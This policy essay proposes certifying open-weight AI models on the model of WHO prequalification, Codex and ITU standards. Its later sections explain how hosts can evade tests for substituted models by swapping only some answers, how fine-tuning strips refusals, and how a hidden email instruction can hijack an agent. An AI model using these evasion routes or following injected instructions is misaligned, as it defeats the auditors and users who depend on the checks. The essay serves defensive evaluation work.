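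This was a failure of inspection, because WHO had examined the evidence but did not visit the places that produced it until patients were already taking the medicines. To its credit, WHO found the problem itself and announced it, although the news was embarrassing for a young program. A certifier of open models could check a developer's benchmark results by running the same weights on the same questions, which is much easier than repeating a study on human volunteers.

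Insecticide-treated bed nets are a case of weak testing and surveillance. In 2020 researchers in Papua New Guinea reported that unused nets made from 2013 onward killed far fewer mosquitoes than older nets of the same WHO-approved brand. Malaria had risen in the country over the same period, though the nets were only one possible cause. A chemical test of a net's total insecticide can miss such a fault because mosquitoes touch only the insecticide on the surface. An AI benchmark can fail similarly if it measures something easier to score than the behavior users depend on. Surveillance also failed, since the nets had been arriving for years before anyone published the finding.

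During the COVID-19 pandemic, WHO judged new vaccines under a faster procedure called emergency use listing. It listed India's Covaxin in November 2021. Inspectors visited the manufacturer in March 2022, four months after the listing, and found deficiencies in production. In April, WHO suspended supply through UN agencies but maintained that the vaccine was safe and effective.

The dispute over Russia's Sputnik V was more political. In 2021, WHO inspectors raised concerns about a plant in Ufa that filled vials. Russian officials described the remaining obstacles to listing as administrative. WHO postponed a further inspection after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and it never listed the vaccine. There is no good evidence that WHO rejected a sound vaccine for political reasons, and it listed the Chinese vaccines from Sinopharm and Sinovac in 2021. But WHO published only a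 summary of the Ufa inspection, and the full application was confidential, so someone who suspected bias could not rule it out.

### AI software for tuberculosis

WHO already evaluates one kind of AI, computer-aided detection software that scores chest X-rays for signs of tuberculosis. Health workers send people who score above a threshold for a laboratory test. In 2021 WHO recommended such software as a substitute for human readers in screening people aged 15 and over. It had evaluations of three products, but could not combine the results because they covered different populations and settings. WHO's *3.2.1 Summary of the evidence and rationale* therefore gives accuracy only as ranges.

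The companies soon released new versions of those three products, and competitors entered the market. In 2024 WHO invited manufacturers to submit their software for a common evaluation. FIND, a Geneva nonprofit that works on diagnostic tests, ran the products on an independent platform, and a WHO advisory group reviewed the results in January 2025. Six products met WHO's standard, according to the statement reproduced in EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025). This process is already a small version of AI certification, with a written standard, an outside laboratory and a published list of the products that passed.

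In 2026 WHO also opened prequalification to this software, as a pilot. According to WHO's *Prequalification of Medical Devices*, a product must first pass a policy assessment by WHO's tuberculosis department. WHO then reviews a dossier and the labelling and inspects the manufacturer's site. The 2026 fee for this is $18,700, according to WHO's *Prequalification Procedure and Fees*, and a company pays a further $3,300 when it wants WHO to assess a change. WHO's *Call for Experts* (2026) offered home-based consultants $350 to $500 a day to do this work and asked for at least ten years' experience with medical devices. Those rates may not attract many AI specialists.

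A draft specification from WHO (2024) gives an idea of what reviewers of AI software might check:

- The version that the company tested should match the version it releases, or the company must justify the difference.
- The images used to train the software must not be the same as those used to test it.
- The data should be consistent with the patients in every country where the company sells the product.
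- The company must keep a log of revisions and assess whether each late change affects safety.

Most of these requirements would also make sense for an open model. The separation of training and test data would be the hardest to check, which is another reason for a certifier to use private questions.

In July 2026 one buyer, the Global Drug Facility, invited suppliers of tuberculosis software to show that they met its quality requirements for a chance at a long-term contract and a place in its catalog, according to i+solutions' *Diagnostics, Medical Devices and Laboratory Supplies Procurement Notices* (2026). The link between evaluation and procurement that made the vaccine list powerful is starting to form for at least one AI product.

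Approved software still needs local adjustment. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Min, 2026) describes a project in Manila that screened 14,739 people and found 633 cases of tuberculosis. The project began with a referral threshold of 25, which matched the 35% of people radiologists had been sending for laboratory tests. Within two weeks the share referred had risen to 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28, and eight months later to 32. Referrals then fell below 25%, while the share of screened people found to have tuberculosis fell only from 4.9% to 4.2%. No central body could have chosen that threshold in advance, because it depended on how many laboratory tests the project could handle.

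Tuberculosis software is also much easier to evaluate than a general model. It checks one kind of image for one disease, and a laboratory test can usually establish the right answer. A general model that advises nurses can receive almost any question, in many languages, and experts may disagree about the best reply.

WHO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications, tried to cover a wider range of health AI. Their Focus Group on AI for Health, which ran from 2018 to 2023, set out to build a common benchmarking process. Expert groups on topics such as skin conditions and symptom checkers were each to assemble test data that developers had not seen, so that a shared platform could score the systems fairly. The focus group produced guidance and trial software, but not a list of approved products that buyers used. A broader WHO and ITU initiative succeeded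 it in 2023. The tuberculosis evaluation got further, with a much narrower task, a laboratory ready to do the testing, and health programs that already wanted the product.

### Prequalification applied to an open model

The table sets out how each stage of vaccine prequalification might work for an open model.

| Stage | For a vaccine | For an open model | Equivalent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority list | WHO and UN buyers choose which products are eligible | Members choose which models and uses to test | Yes |
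| Home regulator | A competent national regulator must already oversee the product | The regulator would usually be American or Chinese | **None that is non-aligned** |
| Dossier | The manufacturer submits production, quality and trial data | The developer may submit records, but the certifier can test the weights without them | Partly |
| Fees | The manufacturer pays, to reach UN buyers | A developer that gives its model away may refuse to pay | Partly |
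| Laboratory testing | Laboratories test samples | Laboratories run the weights on private questions | Yes |
| Factory inspection | Inspectors check production against agreed rules | Training is over, and no agreed rules exist for doing it well | **None** |
| Batch testing | Laboratories test three to five batches a year | Every exact copy of the weights is the same | **None, and none needed** |
| Listing and public report | WHO publishes the result and a summary | The certifier publishes the result, the model's exact version and the conditions of the test | Yes |
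| Variations | The manufacturer reports changes, and some need approval | The developer can report new versions, but users can alter the weights without telling anyone | Partly |
| Surveillance | The manufacturer reports adverse events within 15 days | The developer may not know who runs the model, so users would have to report faults | Partly |
| Suspension and delisting | UN agencies stop buying | The certifier withdraws the certificate, but existing copies keep working | Partly |

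The missing factory inspection is the most serious gap. WHO inspects factories because samples can't reveal every problem with a product. A few vials may pass laboratory tests even if a dirty filling line will contaminate the next thousand. Similarly, a developer may have trained a model, deliberately or carelessly, to behave badly in rare situations that no test includes. Looking at the training data and records might help, but the developer could refuse to show them. Even if the developer cooperated, there is no agreed equivalent of good manufacturing practice for judging how a model was trained. Testing the finished model would therefore have to cover most of what WHO checks through laboratory tests and factory visits combined.

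The lack of batches, by contrast, makes models easier to certify. Vaccine batches differ because they come from living material and imperfect machines, so WHO has to keep sampling them. Model weights are a computer file, so the certifier can publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. A ministry can then calculate the hash of its own copy to confirm that it has the weights the laboratory tested. If anyone has changed even one number in the file, the codes will not match.

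## Writing the standard: lessons from Codex Alimentarius and the ITU

A ministry can use a hash to confirm that it has the model a laboratory tested, but it also needs to know what the model had to do to pass. Someone has to write that standard, and governments have to agree to it. Two UN bodies have done this kind of work for decades, the Codex Alimentarius Commission for food and the ITU for telecommunications. Neither certifies products. National authorities and private certifiers check food against Codex standards, and the ITU considered a certification mark but never introduced one.

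### How Codex writes a standard

The UN's Food and Agriculture Organization and the World Health Organization created Codex in 1963, and more than 180 countries belong to it. Its standards are voluntary. According to the Codex Alimentarius Commission's *About Codex texts*, a country must put them into its own law before anyone can enforce them there.

The standard procedure has eight steps:

1. The Commission, which all members can attend, approves the work.
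2. The secretariat arranges a first draft.
3. Governments and interested organizations comment on it.
4. A specialist committee of governments revises it.
5. The Commission adopts it as a draft standard.
6. Governments and organizations comment again.
7. The committee revises it again.
8. The Commission adopts the final standard.

Under the Codex Alimentarius Commission's rules, writing a standard should not normally take more than five years. An AI standard that took five years and came out in December 2026 would have been started before ChatGPT existed. Codex has a faster procedure that skips the second round of comments, but using it requires two-thirds of the votes. An AI body could have governments agree on the requirements and let experts replace the test questions without a vote.

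For pesticide and animal drug residues in food, Codex separates the science from the politics. Two groups of independent experts do the science, which Codex calls risk assessment. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA) covers additives, contaminants and animal drugs, and the Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues (JMPR) covers pesticides. They estimate an acceptable daily intake, the amount a person could eat every day for life without appreciable risk, and recommend residue limits that keep people's intake below it. Governments then decide whether to adopt the limits, a step called risk management.

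The Codex Alimentarius Commission's *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science* allows governments to consider "other legitimate factors" besides science, but only those that countries can accept worldwide. Members that agree on the health question but object for another reason may decline to accept a standard without blocking it. The Commission must try to reach consensus and may vote only if that fails. Each country then has one vote, and a simple majority decides.

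### How a voluntary standard gained legal weight

Codex standards began to matter more in 1995, when the World Trade Organization (WTO) adopted an agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement). It names Codex as the reference for food safety. If a country's rule conforms to a Codex standard, the WTO presumes the rule is legal. A country can set a stricter rule, but it must justify the rule scientifically, and exporting countries can challenge it.

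The first big test came in 1995, when Codex adopted limits for several growth hormones in beef by 33 votes to 29. The United States and Canada then challenged Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef and won at the WTO in 1998. Europe kept the ban and accepted punitive American tariffs on about $117 million of its exports a year. The Codex standard gave exporters legal grounds to challenge the ban, but it did not change European policy. It also gave governments a reason to fight over the next standard of this kind.

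An AI standard would probably have less legal force than a Codex standard. The SPS Agreement doesn't cover software. Under a separate WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade, governments must base their product regulations on international standards where they can, but that agreement covers goods, and it is unclear whether a downloaded model counts as one. It also exempts governments' own purchasing rules, which are the most likely place for a ministry to require a certificate. Having less legal force could make an AI standard easier to agree on, since countries would have less to lose from a text they disliked.

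### The ractopamine vote

Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle grow leaner. The United States, Canada and Brazil allowed it, while the European Union and China did not. In 2004 JECFA set an acceptable daily intake of up to 1 microgram per kilogram of body weight, which it confirmed in 2006. In 2010 it reviewed new Chinese studies of pigs and estimated that people eating meat within the proposed limits would take in about half the acceptable amount.

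China was still concerned about lungs, which many Chinese people eat and can hold more of the drug than muscle. JECFA's secretariat replied that people eat lung in place of other meat, so even the higher residues did not indicate a health concern. The EU relied on its own food safety authority, which had criticized JECFA for basing the safe intake on a study of only six men. The criticism was reasonable, although the European authority had reviewed JECFA's published evaluation and had not analyzed the original data.

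By 2010 the limits had reached Step 8, but the Commission could not agree to adopt them. Its chair convened 11 members to seek a compromise, and they failed. The official record of the 2011 session, reproduced by the University of Reading (2011), shows that the argument had moved well beyond toxicology. Opponents said that many countries did not allow drugs used only to promote growth, and that consumers' concerns should count. China said that it and the EU produced 70% of the world's pork, so a standard without their support would damage Codex's credibility. Supporters replied that ignoring its own scientists would damage Codex's credibility. Members then held a secret ballot on whether to vote on the limits, and the limits stayed at Step 8.

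The following year Ghana asked for a vote. The US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) records that members voted 92 to 41 to keep the voting secret, 68 to 64 to proceed, and 69 to 67 to adopt the limits. Seven countries abstained in the final vote, according to WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* (2012).

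The losing side did not change its policies. The Council of the European Union objected that such narrow majorities undermined the credibility of Codex standards, and the EU kept its ban. By December, according to the U.S. Embassy Moscow (2012), Russia was refusing meat with any trace of the drug. Taiwan accepted the limits for beef in 2012 but kept its ban on pork containing the drug until 2021. Pork Business' *U.S. Pork Industry Speaks Up on Improving Trade Relationship with China* reports that China still requires American pork to test negative. Large American meat companies, including Tyson and JBS, stopped accepting pigs raised on ractopamine in 2019 and 2020, largely to sell to China, whose refusal affected them more than the UN standard did.

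The dispute recurred in Codex over zilpaterol, a similar drug for cattle. The EU had opposed even asking JECFA to assess it, arguing that it would block consensus whatever the experts found. JECFA assessed the drug anyway, and in 2023 members agreed almost unanimously that its work was sound, according to Leprêtre (2024). They then adopted the limits by only 88 votes to 49. Britain had proposed a footnote saying that countries should trade meat from treated cattle only by mutual agreement, but some members feared that this would create "second class standards".

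If Codex had required a two-thirds majority, the limits for both drugs would have failed. Ractopamine would have needed 91 of the 136 votes cast, and zilpaterol 92 of 137. However, that rule would let a minority block a sound standard indefinitely. By 2012 the limits for a hormone that raises cows' milk production had been stuck at Step 8 for 17 years. An AI certifier would still have more reason than Codex to accept that risk, because a government that rejects one requirement may stop trusting the whole certificate. Codex also agrees on most things. It adopted every standard on its agenda in July 2026, with a few reservations, according to Tomorrow's Food and Feed's *CODEX ALIMENTARIUS*.

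### Industry and poorer countries at Codex

Companies have several ways to influence Codex. For milk and cheese, the secretariat distributes recommendations at Step 2 from the International Dairy Federation, which represents the dairy sector, so industry helps to frame the text before governments comment. In 2025 New Zealand and the United States offered to help examine whether this role was still relevant, according to Leprêtre (2025).

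Companies also attend as observers or within national delegations. The American delegation in 2012 included eight advisers from outside government. In the group that sought a compromise on ractopamine, makers of animal drugs had one of the two observer seats and a consumer organization had the other. Avery, Drake and Lang's *Cracking the Codex* (1993) found that industry representatives made up about a quarter of participants at meetings between 1989 and 1991, and public interest groups about 1%. That imbalance was large, although attendance doesn't prove influence and companies have knowledge that regulators need. JECFA also depends heavily on studies that manufacturers submit. A certifier of open models could do more of its own testing, since it could download the models.

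Poorer countries have trouble sending delegates to Codex meetings. FAO and WHO started a trust fund in 2003 that at first mainly paid for officials to attend. Since 2016 it has concentrated on helping countries build their own food standards programs, because an official who arrives without data or instructions can't contribute much. The United States and the EU, the parties to the biggest disputes, have both given money to the fund, so poorer members have depended partly on them. Delegates from 119 member countries attended in July 2026, so roughly a third of the membership was absent. An AI body would need to pay for members' technical work between meetings as well as their travel.

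### How the ITU turns proposals into recommendations

The ITU has 194 member states, and companies and universities can join too. Any of them can submit a proposal, called a contribution, to a study group on the relevant topic. If the group takes up the work, an editor, often an engineer from one of the companies behind the proposal, combines the contributions into a draft over several meetings. Study groups usually work by consensus, so a company that can send people to every meeting has an advantage over a ministry that can send someone to only one.

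Most technical drafts then follow a fast procedure. Once the study group consents, the ITU posts the text for four weeks. If nobody sends substantial comments, it becomes a recommendation, the ITU's term for a voluntary standard. Drafts with policy or regulatory implications take a slower route in which governments decide, and a single government at the meeting can block approval. So it matters whether members regard a draft as technical. A rule about when a model should refuse a request could seem technical to its author but be seen as censorship by another government.

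### The proposed ITU mark

In 2008, ITU members asked for studies of a program to test whether products conformed to ITU recommendations, including a possible ITU mark. The main supporters were developing countries, many of which lacked testing laboratories and were importing counterfeit phones, or network equipment that didn't work with other companies' equipment.

The United States, European governments and many manufacturers resisted the mark. They said that industry already had certification schemes, that another would add costs and delay, and that the ITU had no experience as a certifier and might be liable for faulty products. ITU recommendations are also often too inexact for a laboratory to pass or fail a product against them. They contain options, so two products can follow the same recommendation and still fail to work together.

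Members postponed a decision on the mark, and the ITU has not introduced it. The ITU kept the less controversial parts of the program, including a database where companies can list conforming products, a procedure for recognizing laboratories, events where companies test equipment together, and training for developing countries. These are useful, but a listing based on a company's own declaration falls well short of certification.

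The manufacturers had an interest in avoiding another test, but they were right about duplication. An AI certifier would be in a better position because no established scheme certifies how open models behave. It would still need large buyers committed to using its results, which WHO prequalification had and the ITU mark lacked.

### Facial recognition and "New IP"

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were among the Chinese companies proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and other surveillance. The drafts described uses such as police monitoring of public places. Human rights lawyers objected that the drafts mixed technical specifications with policy, and that few people at the meetings represented the public. ITU recommendations are not binding, but developing countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt them as policy because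 they lack the resources to write their own.

The companies used an open process as intended, and American and European companies could have submitted rival drafts, though many preferred to work in other standards bodies. Still, a government that adopts a text for practical reasons may not notice that the company selling the equipment wrote it. A certifier could let developers comment publicly on its standards but not edit them.

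In September 2019 Huawei, Chinese telephone companies and China's industry ministry made a far more ambitious proposal, called "New IP". They wanted the ITU to develop new basic rules for moving data across networks because they said existing internet protocols could not support future uses such as holograms. Western governments feared that the design would give states more control over their citizens' connections. The Internet Engineering Task Force, the mainly volunteer body that maintains the existing protocols, replied that it had seen no evidence that a redesign was necessary. The proposal never gained enough support, although some of its ideas returned under other names.

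In both cases a vague boundary between engineering and politics caused trouble. The ITU stopped "New IP" because powerful members noticed it and objected. Narrower drafts attract less attention, so a certifier would need staff who look for political choices in technical text and point them out to members.

### What existing AI standards cover

An AI certifier would have few existing standards to adopt. The best-known, ISO/IEC 42001 (2023), applies to organizations. It requires a company to set an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit its own work and correct problems. An independent certifier can check all this, and a company that does it well is probably less likely to release a carelessly made model. But the certifier could approve the company without testing its model.

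| Document | What it covers | Can a model pass or fail? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | How an organization manages its AI work | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on managing AI risks | No |
| ISO/IEC 42005 (2025) | Guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on people | No |
| ISO/IEC 25059 (2023) | Qualities to consider in an AI system, such as robustness | No, it sets no pass marks |
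| ISO/IEC TS 4213 (2022) | How to measure the accuracy of systems that sort items into classes | No, it gives methods only |
| GB/T 45654-2025 (China) | Security of generative AI services, including their answers | Yes, as part of a service |

MLCommons, an industry consortium, comes closer with AILuminate, a benchmark that grades models' responses to hazardous requests from "poor" to "excellent". But governments did not negotiate those grades, and most are relative to the performance of reference models. A certifier could borrow the testing method, but its members would still have to decide what performance was good enough.

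### Behavior that states could agree on

Codex's rule about "other legitimate factors" suggests that a requirement belongs in the standard if nearly all members would apply it to a model from their own country. The following table sorts some candidate requirements by this test.

| Requirement for the model | Prospects | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses help with mass-casualty weapons | Good | Separating weapons work from legitimate biology and chemistry |
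| Refuses to produce sexual material involving children | Good | Testing without creating illegal material |
| Resists hijacking when it works as an agent | Good | Attacks change quickly |
| Is equally safe across languages | Good | Choosing and paying for the languages |
| Gives safe medical advice | Fair | National guidelines differ |
| Treats political parties and governments fairly | Poor | No shared definition of fairness |
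| Respects religion | Poor | Some states punish blasphemy and others protect it |
| Describes disputed history correctly | Poor | Governments reject each other's accounts |

Weapons are a good place to start because the law already exists. The United States and China both belong to the treaties that ban biological and chemical weapons, and a 2004 UN Security Council resolution obliges all states not to help private groups obtain those weapons or nuclear ones. Governments would still disagree about details, such as which questions about dangerous viruses a model should refuse, because a model that refuses them all is of little use to a vaccine laboratory. As with food residues, experts could propose the limits and governments could decide whether to accept them.

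Hijacking is even less political. If a hidden instruction in an email makes a hospital's agent send out patient records, the leak harms the hospital whichever country built the model. Intelligence agencies might privately value such weaknesses, but a government would find it awkward to argue in public that agents should follow instructions from strangers.

A model could meet a rule that only requires equal safety across languages by being equally unsafe in all of them. A standard could therefore set both a ceiling on unsafe answers in any language and a maximum gap between languages. For example, the ceiling could be 5%, and no language could be more than 2 percentage points worse than the best. A model with 1% unsafe answers in English and 4% in Swahili would exceed the gap, and one with 8% in both would exceed the ceiling. These figures are invented, and members would have to negotiate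 the real ones. Most members would have a language that benefits from such a rule, which should help it win support.

Excluding the United States and China would not remove conflicts over values. India and Pakistan both claim Kashmir. Many countries call the mass killing of Armenians from 1915 a genocide, but Turkey rejects that description. Pakistani law allows the death penalty for insulting the Prophet Muhammad, while French law protects mockery of religion. Human rights treaties offer only limited help. China has signed but never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States ratified it with a reservation about its ban on certain kinds of hateful speech.

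A body that put these subjects to a vote would risk repeating the ractopamine case with less scientific basis for its decision. JECFA could at least estimate how much of the drug was safe to eat. Experts can measure how often a model repeats a government's position, but they can't derive an acceptable rate from the data.

### Certifying disclosure of political behavior

The body could instead publish how a model handles political subjects and certify only that the account is accurate, much as a food label can state how much sugar a product contains without forbidding the sugar. The account could include results like CAISI's finding that Kimi K2 Thinking followed the Chinese Communist Party's line more in Chinese than in English, alongside results for the positions of the American and other governments. An education ministry could then decide for itself whether the differences mattered.

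Even disclosure can be contentious. One of the longest discussions at Codex in July 2026 was about whether spice labels should state the country of harvest. With political behavior, the difficulty starts with choosing the questions, because whoever writes them decides which subjects are controversial and which claims count as a government's "position". If a model denies that soldiers killed civilians around Tiananmen Square in 1989, a neutral profile could present that falsehood as one viewpoint among several, but if the body marks the answer wrong, it is judging political content again.

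This is a strong objection to a political score, but a weaker one to publishing the answers themselves. Each member could submit the same number of questions, and the body could publish every question with its author's name and the model's full answers in several languages. The certificate would state only that the model gave these answers under these conditions. Some members would submit loaded questions, but readers could see who wrote them.

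Buyers might still mistake disclosure for approval, so the body should publish models' answers to political questions separately from the safety certificate. Developers might refuse to take part, since some answers could get them into trouble with their own governments, but the body could put the questions to an open-weight model without the developer's permission.

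## What the certificate covers when anyone can change the model

A laboratory tests one set of files, but many people who use an open model run a different version under the same name. A clinic with an ordinary computer needs a smaller copy, and a ministry without servers pays a company to run the model. A certificate has to state which version it covers, because a pass for one may be weak evidence about another.

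### Four things with one name

A health ministry that chooses an open model could end up with any of these:

- the released files, exactly as the developer posted them
- a compressed copy, in which someone has stored the weights less precisely so that the model fits on a cheaper machine (engineers call this quantization)
- a hosted copy, which a company runs on its own computers with its own settings and hidden instructions
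- a retrained version, which someone has trained further for a particular job, as Qmed Asia did with MedGemma.

A hash can confirm only that a user has the released files. The certifier should publish one for every file, not just the weights, because changing the files that control how text is split into tokens or how conversations are formatted can also alter the model's answers. Compressed and retrained copies won't match the published hashes, and a mismatch doesn't show whether someone rounded some of the weights or sabotaged the model. Users of a hosted copy can't check the hashes because they don't have the files.

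Some developers compress their models before releasing them. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a guide to running the model, lists 2.8 trillion parameters in a 4-bit format. A certifier could test the compressed files directly, but they would take up about 1.4 terabytes, so most ministries would have to use a hosting provider.

### Checking a compressed copy

In principle, an outsider can check a compressed copy by compressing the certified weights in the same way and comparing the two files. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined the 200 most downloaded collections of models in a popular compressed format, 198 of which contained usable files. None recorded enough information for an outsider to repeat the compression exactly. The original weights and other input data were usually available, but details of the software and machine used for the compression usually were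 not.

Those details matter because different computers round numbers slightly differently. Liu and Tsai tried to recreate eight compressed files from four Qwen models whose publisher had disclosed more than most. The published information was enough to recreate only one. When they added a compiler setting and a list of how strongly each part of the model had been compressed, seven of the eight matched the originals exactly on a common type of processor.

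A signature from whoever compressed the model would not solve this, because it shows who made the file but not that the file came from the certified weights. The simplest solution is for the certifier to make a few standard compressed copies itself, test them and publish their hashes. It should test them even if the compression was faithful, since a developer could build weights that misbehave only once someone compresses them.

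### The Huawei evaluation centre

The British government had a similar problem with telephone equipment. In November 2010, under an agreement with the government, Huawei opened a centre in Banbury to inspect its own products for security faults. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff held high-level British security clearances, and from 2014 a board chaired by a senior British cyber security official oversaw their work.

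The staff read source code, the text that programmers write, but network equipment runs binaries, the machine instructions a compiler makes from that text. To know that they had inspected the right code, the staff had to compile it and get the same binary running in British networks. Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems* describes this as the government's aim for all Huawei products in the country. In 2019 the board still could not confirm the match, according to Tom's Hardware's *UK Report*, so Huawei could in theory have submitted clean code and installed something else.

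According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021*, Huawei achieved the match for eight product builds in 2020 and promised it for all official releases of its network products sold in Britain from that December. The centre was ten years old by then, and the government had already decided in July to remove Huawei from British 5G networks by 2027, after new American sanctions made its future products harder to assess.

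The inspections were still useful. In 2019 the centre found critical vulnerabilities in equipment for home and office connections, which Huawei later fixed. Faults in the source code were worth fixing even if the binary didn't match it, but finding no faults meant much less without a match. A certifier of open models would be better placed, because it could download the same files as everyone else instead of relying on the developer to hand over the right ones.

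### Same weights, different hosts

Moonshot AI began testing other companies' hosted copies of its Kimi models after users complained about the copies' tool calls, which a model uses to have other software do something, such as look up a patient's record. Moonshot's *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the responses with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same requests as Moonshot's does, and whether the calls follow the required format.

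For the first check, Moonshot calculates

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of the host's tool calls that Moonshot's service also made, and recall is the share of Moonshot's calls that the host also made. Because models answer with some randomness, even Moonshot's own service matched itself only 84% of the time on average for the 0905 version of Kimi K2. Moonshot accepted anything above 80%.

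In November 2025, two of the twelve outside hosts of that version, Groq (70%) and Nebius (51%), fell below the mark. All of Groq's calls were in the right format, so a format check alone would have missed the problem. Four other hosts met the mark for agreement, but more than a quarter of their calls were malformed. A hospital using one of those four might have concluded that Kimi K2 was unreliable, even though the same weights produced no format errors elsewhere.

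Most of this probably had nothing to do with cheating. Moonshot traced many early complaints to hosts using the wrong settings, according to Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how an engineer who ran Kimi K2 on vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, at first got results very different from Moonshot's. *The Silent Hyperparameter* (2026) reports that a small Llama model scored ten percentage points lower on a mathematics test with one serving program than with the reference software. The choice of program rarely changed the ranking of models, but it could change whether a model meets a certifier's pass mark.

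Hosted models can also change from day to day. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that repeatedly sampled hosts' answers. In November 2025 it detected a change almost every time it checked DeepInfra, a host of the same Kimi K2 version, while Moonshot's service stayed stable. But all 1,365 of DeepInfra's tool calls in Moonshot's test that month were in the right format. A change in the answers is a reason to test again but doesn't prove that the service has become worse.

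Moonshot has since released a broader set of six checks, which take about 15 hours on two servers with eight processors each. The company has a conflict of interest because it sells access to Kimi in competition with the hosts it grades, but it has published half of the tool-call requests, so outsiders can repeat part of the work. A neutral certifier could run similar checks against its own copy of the certified weights.

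### Catching a substituted model

A dishonest host could save money by answering with a cheaper model. The French government already faces a milder form of this problem. Its platform for comparing models can't always detect whether a host is serving a compressed version, according to *compar:IA* (2026).

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical test for whether a host is serving an altered model. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the model, then measures whether the two sets of answers differ more than chance would explain. In simulations with about ten answers per prompt, the test had a median 77% chance of detecting changes such as compression. In the summer of 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services for Llama models, for less than a dollar per audit.

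A host could evade that test by using another model for only some answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test did no better than chance when a host did this for 20% of its answers. Honest hosts could also fail the test if they used different serving software.

A newer test, *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for honest differences in settings. It runs the claimed model on each of the host's answers and calculates

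z = Σ(sₜ − Hₜ) / √(Σσₜ²).

sₜ measures how surprising the answer's t-th word or word fragment is to the claimed model, Hₜ is the surprise expected from that model, and σₜ² is the variance of that surprise. An honest host's settings tend to shift all the scores together, so the test first corrects for a shift across the whole batch. It then counts the answers whose z is still above 3 and flags the host if there are more than honest settings would produce.

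With 200 requests per audit, *API-TAIL* wrongly flagged honest hosts at most 7% of the time across 26 real services. When a host replaced 10% of its answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. Two older tests, adjusted to allow for the same honest settings, never detected it in the setups used for comparison. But in one setup with ordinary user settings, *API-TAIL* never detected a host that replaced 10% of its answers with those of an earlier release of the same model.

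Checks are stronger when the host cooperates. *DiFR* (2025) shows that a tester can detect 4-bit compression almost perfectly within 300 tokens (word fragments) if the host and tester use the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices. A certifier could require hosts that want its approval to share a seed, or ask them to use hardware that signs a record of what it ran. Either way, each host would need a certificate for its own service, with frequent checks, because it can change the settings at any time.

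### Testing what a hostile user could make of the model

Anyone with a model's weights can remove its safeguards. A certificate could still report how often the released model refuses dangerous requests, which is useful to a ministry that plans to run it unchanged. To estimate what a hostile user could do with the model, the certifier would need to test an altered copy.

OpenAI did this before it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained private copies to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an adversary with technical skill and millions of dollars of computing, but unable to build such a model from scratch.

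On one set of biology questions, the altered copy beat human experts while the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, so someone who tested only the released model would have learned nothing about its knowledge. The altered copy still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, and worse than OpenAI's closed o3 model on all but one of the company's biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological threat. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group concluded that the altered gpt-oss did not reach that level in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity either.

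OpenAI also argued that the release would add little risk, because on most of its biology tests another open model already scored about as well. It had not altered those other models, so it probably underestimated them, which makes the comparison cautious. But if every developer relied on this argument and compared its model only with the best one already available, open models could become dangerous through a series of small steps that each seem unimportant. A certifier should report a model's absolute level of capability as well as the difference from existing models.

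OpenAI evaluated its own model, though SecureBio, an outside group, ran some of the biology tests. A certifier could repeat the exercise, but the assumed budget is comparable to India's entire initial allocation for AI trust and safety. The certifier would also have to secure the altered copy, which might be more dangerous than any model it had certified.

### Leaving dangerous material out of training

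A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model by filtering its training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters, some on ordinary data and others on data without the documents about dangerous biology that their filters caught. The stricter filter removed about 8% of the documents. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on unrelated tasks. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens (word fragments) of further training on the removed subject, over ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training.

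That is a large improvement, but 300 million fragments is only about 0.05% of the amount originally used to train the models, so a well-funded adversary could train them on more. The filtered models could also use dangerous information that someone gave them, for example through a search tool.

A weak filter on training data may do very little. OpenAI roughly halved several biology datasets when it trained gpt-oss, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect when they compared gpt-oss with a similar model trained on the full datasets. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) concludes that filtering works for whole fields of science but not for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. It is unclear whether filtering can work for hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

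In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also trained the model to do worse on the unwanted subject while it learned everything else. In a billion-parameter model, restoring the lost knowledge took over 20 times as much further training as with filtering alone. They used medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. A health ministry would want to keep medical knowledge, so a certifier should test whether a filter has removed too much.

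Filtering might also work better as models grow. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites evidence for this, but the evidence comes from models with at most 1.8 billion parameters, less than a thousandth the size of Kimi K3.

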